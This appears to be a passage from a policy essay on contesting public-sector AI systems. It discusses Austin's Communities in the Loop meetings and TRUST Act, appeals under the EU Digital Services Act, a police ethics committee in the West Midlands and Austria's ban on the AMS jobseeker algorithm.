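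The theory is clearer about who may ask (those closest to the harm), what they may question (anything, including the purpose) and what should follow (a pause or a change of course) than about who must answer. Johnson argues that communities need means of accountability beyond formal regulation, which usually comes after a system is in use. But a community alone can't stop a company or a city department. Unless a law or contract protects the community's power to pause a system, the institution grants that power voluntarily and can withdraw it when someone tries to use it.

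### Communities in the Loop

Measure has tried part of this approach in Austin, Texas, through a programme called Communities in the Loop. Measure, the city and the Austin AI Alliance held five meetings in 2025 and 2026. About 409 residents took part. Styles and colleagues describe the residents as "cogovernors" and report that briefs based on their views directly informed recommendations on the city's AI policy.

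The City of Austin (2025) announced one of these events more modestly, inviting residents to hear about its work with AI, attend an "AI 101" session and join a "community listening session". Both descriptions may be sincere, but a cogovernor, unlike someone at a listening session, could expect to overrule an official occasionally.

Austin made a firmer promise to the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make public commitments. The partnership's *Explore and establish a process for AI accountability* lists Measure among the partners. The city promised to assess AI tools before buying them, let staff and residents report errors, bias and abuse, and create procedures for investigating the reports. It planned to start using this framework by December 2025, and the full commitment runs until the end of 2026.

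If the city keeps this promise, residents will have somewhere to send objections, and officials will have to look into them. But in *Inception Report*, an evaluation for the plan's local monitoring body, Port rated the commitment's verifiability "unclear" and asked for more specific objectives. Members of the monitoring body had helped create the plan, so they weren't complete outsiders.

The city's chief information officer replied to a council resolution on AI on 23 December 2025. The reply, *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025), still described the process for dealing with bias, errors and abuse as a project under way. The memo doesn't mention the Communities in the Loop meetings, although it includes plans for a survey of residents' views on the city's use of AI. The council had told staff to work with a community-led AI advisory committee,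 but that committee isn't among the dozen departments, boards and commissions the memo names as contributors. Its members may have contributed less formally, but the memo gives little sign that residents were governing any part of the city's use of AI.

The same resolution called for the city to immediately suspend any tool that showed discriminatory bias in breach of its guidelines. The council gave this power to city management. Residents who came to the meetings could report a problem but couldn't trigger a suspension.

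In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned that participation of this kind can be extractive. An organisation takes people's knowledge and labour, and perhaps the credit for involving them, while they gain little control. The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. So far, the Austin meetings look most like consultation. They would be stronger than that if the city had to answer each recommendation in public and residents could appeal refusals to the elected council.

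It is also unclear whom the participants represented. Five meetings with about 80 people each are a serious effort, but Austin has nearly a million residents. People with the time and interest to discuss AI may differ from the people a city system is most likely to harm. Measure could partly address this by publishing how it recruited participants and where they disagreed, since even neighbours who face the same harm can want different remedies.

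### The thirteen-organisation pilot

Measure is testing the theory more directly with thirteen community-led organisations, which receive free help planning research projects. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, pays for the programme. Each organisation works through twelve steps on a digital platform that uses generative AI. In the first step, a team discusses the problem it wants to address, and the AI turns the discussion and outside data into a fuller problem statement.

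The team must then check the text for stereotypes, cultural misreadings, invented facts, missing people and "deficit framing", which describes people only by what they lack. The team answers the platform's questions about whose voices are missing, what the text assumes and what history matters, and the AI then revises its text. In Zameshia Williams's example, a language model may describe people in a humanitarian crisis as if they were merely passive victims. A reviewer who knows little about those people might let this pass, and the description could then shape the whole project.

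This is a sensible way to review AI-written text, but it tests only a small part of the theory. The teams review output from a tool they use for their own projects and can change any paragraph they dislike. A claimant who objects to a city's fraud model has no such control. Even excellent results would not show whether a city would believe her or pause the model. The platform also prompts each team at every step, which could cause the same fatigue as a coding agent's approval requests.

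The results were incomplete when Styles and colleagues published their essay in June 2026, and no independent assessment of the pilot or the Austin meetings seems to have appeared since. Measure developed the theory, runs the platform and supports the teams, so outside evaluation would be especially useful. Researchers could give some teams the platform without the prompts, then ask reviewers who don't know which teams had the prompts to check the finished documents for stereotypes and errors.

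### A right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest AI decisions. Such a right helps someone who already has a decision to object to, whereas community questioning depends on people joining a process, often before anything has gone wrong. American proposals had concentrated on governing whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something from them.

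"The Right to Contest AI" (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies ways of contesting decisions by whether they set precise rules or broad standards, and whether they are procedural or substantive. Under a precise rule, a claimant refused benefits might have 30 days to object and the benefits office 14 days to reply. Under a broad standard, the office might have to give her a fair review within a reasonable time. Both are procedural, so the office could comply fully and refuse her again for the same reason. A substantive right would give her grounds for winning, for example if the office couldn't show that changes of bank account predict fraud. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is vague about both procedure and substance, because Article 22 sets neither a deadline nor a test for who should win.

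The grounds on which a challenge can succeed largely determine how much of the system a person can question. A claimant who may dispute only her own record can't challenge the criterion applied to it. Even if a claimant is allowed to challenge the criterion and wins, someone has to make the office apply the ruling to other people.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) offers designers a framework, drawn from published research, of features and practices that might keep systems responsive to human intervention throughout their life. The features include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outside groups examine the system. The practices include quality checks before and after launch, third-party oversight, and "agonistic" development, which treats conflict between participants as legitimate instead of seeking consensus.

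This framework covers more than an appeal does, because an outside group with the right tools could examine labels and thresholds as well as individual outputs. But as with the tutors' feedback tool, design alone can't make anyone respond.

Austin's treatment of its own employees shows how a right to contest can be weakened between a council's request and the staff's response. The council asked the city manager to explore letting employees use the grievance process to contest decisions that AI made or influenced, with guaranteed access to human review and a right to appeal. In the staff response, Laake promised plain-language explanations and advance notice where applicable, and changes so that the unions would be notified, but did not mention appeals. An employee might therefore learn how a tool had affected her shifts but have no new way to object.

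### Appeals against content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, contains a working right to contest platforms' decisions. A platform that removes a user's post must state its reasons, including the law or company rule it relied on and whether it used automated means. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. The platform must reverse an unjustified decision and can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

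These appeals correct one weakness in ordinary content moderation. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that before a moderator sees anything, software selects the suspicious posts and determines which to remove immediately and which to send to a person. The moderator then ticks boxes that correspond to the company's policies. An appeal gives users another way to get a post in front of a person, including one that the software removed without human review.

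The person who hears an appeal normally applies the company's existing policies. Suppose a filter removes a charity's photograph showing how to check for breast cancer, and the charity wins its appeal because the rules allow medical images. The company restores the photograph, but the filter may remove a similar photograph from another charity the next day. If the rules banned all nudity, the charity would probably lose its appeal, even if most users thought the ban foolish. An outside body might take a broader view, but the company could ignore it.

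The Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but these numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal against 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,200 posts. It has reversed 30 percent of the contested removals and 1.2 percent of all removals. Neither figure is the error rate, which also depends on how many of the other 96,000 removals were mistakes. That number could be close to zero if users appealed against nearly every mistake, or 28,800 if the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones.

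A platform may receive few appeals because it makes few mistakes, or because people don't know they can appeal or don't think it's worth the trouble. Each user has to notice that their content was removed, understand why and write a complaint. Organisations that handle many complaints can spread that work across cases, and may also notice that one rule causes most of the problems.

The Digital Services Act lets some people question a platform's rules and algorithms, but through procedures separate from user appeals. The largest platforms must assess the wider risks of their services every year, take steps to reduce them and submit to independent audits. The European Commission can demand information from these platforms and fine them. A user whose photograph is removed isn't a party to the audit and can't get the photograph restored through it. Appeals and audits would support each other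 better if the platform had to review a rule once enough users had won appeals against its application.

Clyde wants citizens, not technology companies or low-ranking reviewers, to decide which values automated decisions should follow. He also argues, much as Relins and Birks do, that reviewing every decision properly would remove the need for automation. This objection applies less to appeals, because reviewers consider only the decisions that people contest.

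### Permission before deployment

Appeals can begin only after a system has affected someone. If an institution needed permission to use a system, it would have to justify the system earlier, and another body could refuse it. It is often unclear who could refuse. At a workshop in Eindhoven in 2025, researchers asked participants to play the developers, users and subjects of two decision systems, one in healthcare and one in welfare. According to AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), none of the participants, including those playing developers, could see a way to prevent a system from being built and used. Each group assumed that the others had more control.

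This was a role-playing exercise, so it can't show how much power real developers have. But the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the same problem exists in government, where too many American state leaders consider how to implement AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate. Green's proposal for democratic approval in advance would reverse that order.

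Early questioning doesn't always come with a power to refuse. Police in the English West Midlands bring data projects to an ethics committee, sometimes before they have settled the method. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Predicting Violence Briefing* (2020), they asked the committee for immediate concerns about a model that would predict where violent crime was likely. They planned to return with the methods and findings after analysing the data, so the committee could question both the idea and the result. But the commissioner describes the committee's work as advice that the commissioner and the chief constable consider when making their own decisions.

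The committee publishes its papers and minutes, so the public could find out if the police ignored its advice. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's influence, partly through 26 interviews. Its members come from universities, industry, policing and public or charitable bodies. They can understand a technical proposal better than most residents can, but someone the police repeatedly stop might still want a member who knows what that is like.

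Austin's elected council has more power over its departments. Before the city adopted new surveillance rules, a proposed $2 million contract for security trailers around its parks came before the council twice, in the summer of 2025 and on 5 February 2026. *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the city withdrew the contract both times after public opposition. The council never voted it down, so the city could bring it back. *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (FOX 7 Austin, 2026) reports that Council Member Chito Vela expected the city to do so.

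On the same day in February, the council approved Vela's plan for the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act. It passed the resulting ordinance on 23 April by ten votes to none, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), an unofficial record of the council's work. Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* reports that departments now need the council's approval to buy, accept funding for or use many surveillance tools. They also need approval to put an existing tool to a new use or share its data with another agency. A vote on spending alone would not cover a free camera system, or an old one that police started using for a different purpose.

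A department must publish its reasons for wanting a surveillance tool, and its plans to protect privacy, at least four weeks before it intends to use the tool, according to City Cast Austin. Residents can then speak at the council meeting, the department has to justify its request, and the council can refuse. This process meets all the conditions for accountability, but the ordinance covers only surveillance technology, so a model that scored benefit claims might never come before the council.

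The procedure has weaknesses. The department that wants a tool also writes the case for it, so councillors may need independent advice to find what the department has left out. They may also have too little time. One member, Marc Duchen, complained that colleagues unfamiliar with the TRUST Act had about three days to understand a 17-page policy. A council also answers to voters, but the people a tool affects most may be few or, like many migrants, unable to vote.

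Texas law may limit how far other cities can go. *Ethics First*, from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that a state law placed new limits on how local governments can regulate AI systems and their developers. Rules on what a city itself buys are probably safer than rules on what companies may sell. Nearby Pflugerville took a similar approach after cancelling a contract for surveillance cameras. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) reports that the city's October 2026 ordinance covers AI as well as surveillance. A commission of residents will advise, but the council must approve high-risk tools.

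### A refusal in Austria

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority, which is outside the control of the country's Public Employment Service (AMS), prohibited an AMS algorithm. The system used personal data to estimate jobseekers' prospects in the labour market, and AMS intended it to influence who received training. According to netzpolitik.org's *Datenschutzbehörde stoppt Jobcenter-Algorithmus*, the authority demanded a legal basis for the system.

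A federal court soon lifted the ban, and netzpolitik.org's *Gericht macht Weg für den AMS-Algorithmus wieder frei* reported that AMS might introduce the system nationwide the following spring. A higher court then overturned that judgment and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for AMS again, finding that the system complied with the GDPR and that advisers kept full authority over decisions, as Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* explains.

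By the time AMS won in court, it had already had to delete all the system's data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The authority's order therefore stopped the system permanently, even though the court annulled the order five years later.

The dispute did not settle whether AMS should score jobseekers, though people who opposed the system may welcome the result. The authority asked whether the law allowed the system. A jobseeker might have objected that the money should pay for more training places, or that past discrimination by employers would lower her predicted chances. Neither objection is mainly about legal authority to process data. Having a human in the loop also helped AMS, because the court could point to advisers who made the final decision.

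The five-year dispute suggests that quick appeals should be available against refusals as well as approvals. When a mistaken order blocks a useful system, both the institution and the people the system would have helped have grounds for complaint. Delay also does harm when the existing process is poor, as Amsterdam's measurements of its own caseworkers showed.

A refusal body also has to make its decision when it knows least about how a system will behave. One participant in the Eindhoven workshop observed that the risks seemed obvious in hindsight, but the benefits had been much easier to describe beforehand. The West Midlands practice of presenting a project twice, first in principle and later with findings, would help if the body could refuse the project both times. A council could first vote on whether the purpose justified a limited trial, then require a new vote before wider use. The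 trial would need an end date, so that the system would stop automatically if the department never returned with results.
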